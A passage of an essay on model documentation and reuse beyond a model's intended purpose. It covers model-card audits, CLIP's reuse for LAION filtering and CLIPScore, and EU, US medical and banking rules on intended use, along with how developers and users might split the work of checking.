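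Many of the existing cards seem to be nearly empty. The most common words across all of them included "information", "needed" and "optional", probably because Hugging Face's standard template prints "More Information Needed" in blank fields. "Limitations" was also among the twenty most common words, but it is a heading in the same template, so the count doesn't show that developers stated any limitations.

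In an earlier audit, published in 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 Hugging Face model cards and found that only about 17% had a completed section on limitations. If that share still held in 2025, only about 12% of all models, with or without cards, would have had one. Models with cards accounted for about 90% of downloads, so documentation is better for the models people use most.

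Bajcsy and Keyrouz also tested whether better-documented models are more popular. They used a crude measure of a card's quality, the number of words it shared with a proposed standard template. The rank correlation between this measure and downloads was 0.33 in a sample of moderately downloaded models and −0.04 among the most popular ones. The first result could mean that good cards attract users, or that developers write better cards for models that are already popular. Liang and colleagues tested causation more directly by writing detailed cards for 42 popular models, and saw a moderate rise in downloads. But downloads don't show whether anyone used the models more carefully.

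### CLIP

CLIP is a clear example of a model that people used beyond the limits stated in its model card. OpenAI released CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, in 2021. The card described it as a tool for researchers and put every deployed use out of scope, commercial or not. Even experimental image search was out of scope unless someone had first tested CLIP thoroughly on the categories involved. However, OpenAI published the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it for almost anything.

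Within months, people were using CLIP's score for new purposes. The non-profit LAION used it to build huge public datasets, keeping a picture from the web only if its score showed that it matched its caption well enough. Developers then trained image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on these datasets. Other researchers turned the score into CLIPScore, a measure of how well a program describes a picture.

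It's debatable how much of this broke the card's rules. LAION built its datasets for research, which the card allowed, and other people made the products. The reuse was also partly a success, because CLIPScore matched human judgements more closely than older measures did and didn't need human-written captions for comparison.

In 2024, Rachel Hong and colleagues studied a dataset filtered with CLIP and found that the filter removed data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, an effect its users hadn't measured. A card that prohibits all deployment is little help with this problem because it doesn't distinguish a caption filter from a surveillance camera. A list of the groups and kinds of image on which nobody had tested the score would have been more useful to LAION.

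One case can't show how often people ignore cards, but it suggests that a written limit has little effect when the licence contradicts it and nobody has to respond to it. The warning that Wisconsin's courts attach to COMPAS scores has a similar weakness, because judges must receive it but need not produce any new evidence.

### Legal duties in late 2026

In the EU, a company's legal duties can depend on the purpose it gives an AI system. The AI Act, passed in 2024, defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider, roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, has far more duties than the deployer, which uses it. But under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose becomes its provider if the change makes the system high-risk. For example, an employer that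 turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would have to manage its risks, document it and assess whether it complies with the Act. The original provider must give the new one the necessary information, unless it has clearly ruled out such a change.

These duties were to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

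The article applies to a change of purpose, so it may not cover a hospital that uses a score for its stated purpose on a very different population. The Act also wouldn't normally treat a feed-ranking objective applied to political posts as high-risk. It does address objective functions directly in its rules for high-risk systems, whose technical documentation must explain what the system "is designed to optimise for". Developers of general-purpose models have had a similar duty since August 2025, but they must give that documentation to regulators on request and don't have to publish it.

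American medical-device law puts most of the burden on manufacturers. They need the Food and Drug Administration's permission to market a device for a major new use, and the agency can look at advertising as well as labels to determine the intended use. Manufacturers of AI devices can get some future changes approved in advance, but only if the changes stay within the intended use. Doctors may still use a device off-label. Some software that supports doctors' decisions isn't legally a device, provided the doctor can review the basis for its recommendations.

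A separate US rule covers electronic health records. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified record software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply with it, including its intended use and the uses they caution against. This is close to a compulsory model card. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider effort to deregulate health software.

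Banks had one of the oldest sets of rules on reusing models. On 17 April 2026, three US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, states that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. It advises banks to consider further analysis of the new use and to review their controls. It also says they should validate models they buy, even if the seller keeps the code or data secret.

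But the guidance is not enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. It therefore covers a credit score at a large bank, but probably not a reward model used to train the bank's chatbot.

Regulators have begun to fill that gap. A framework for bank examiners from the OCC (2026) covers banks' use of "Super Intelligence", including for credit decisions and customer service. One of its components is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use". In September 2026, regulators also proposed new guidance on the risks of relying on outside companies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

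### Dividing the work between developers and users

Under the 2014 testing standards, the user has to justify a new use. That makes sense, because the user knows the local population and can see what happens afterwards. A developer who releases a model to the public can't anticipate every use and may never learn who has downloaded it.

Users can't do the job alone, however. According to the Federal Reserve's guidance, sellers may withhold the code, data and methods that a bank would have if it had built the model itself. A small landlord or clinic has even less chance of finding a hidden flaw. The developer can also document a fault once for all users, who would otherwise each have to discover it themselves.

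It seems fairest to give the developer and the user the work each is best placed to do. The developer should disclose the function's origin, evidence, assumptions and known faults, and tell existing users about any new fault it discovers. The user should compare those assumptions with the new setting, gather any missing evidence, and name a person who can stop the use. If the developer won't disclose enough for the comparison, the user should either have an independent organisation test the function or find a different function. SafeRent's settlement has a similar rule for scoring tenants with housing vouchers.

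A developer takes on more responsibility if it promotes an objective function for a new use or helps a customer adapt the function to that use. Selling a function for a purpose should count as intending that purpose, as it does under the EU's definition.

When responsibility is split, each side may assume the other has done the checking. The supplier of Ariane's guidance units followed the specification it received, and the people who wrote that specification relied on equipment that had already flown. A record that names a person for each check makes this mistake easier to notice.

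### The cost of strict purpose limits

Strict limits would have blocked some valuable reuse, such as the use of MELD to rank patients waiting for a liver. Researchers would have lost a useful measure of captions if they had read CLIP's model card as a ban on new uses. Limits also encourage developers who fear blame to write defensively. They can prohibit nearly everything and lose nothing if people use the model anyway, or they can define the purpose so broadly that no use falls outside it. Strict limits also favor large companies, which can afford lawyers and validation studies more easily than a charity or a small hospital can.

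These are strong objections to forbidding any use beyond the original purpose, but weaker objections to requiring a check before such use. Researchers did check MELD before the United States adopted it. In the car industry, an unmet assumption doesn't automatically rule out a part, since the integrator can add a safety measure instead.

The amount of checking can also depend on the stakes. The Federal Reserve's guidance tells banks to judge a model by its purpose and by how much depends on its output, and to monitor minor models lightly. Under the guidance, an urgent need may justify using a model before validation is complete, as long as the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limits and considers controls such as restricting its use. A hospital short of ventilators could similarly have used SOFA provisionally and compared its predictions with deaths each week. A researcher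 who wants to sort holiday photos with CLIP would need only a line in a notebook.
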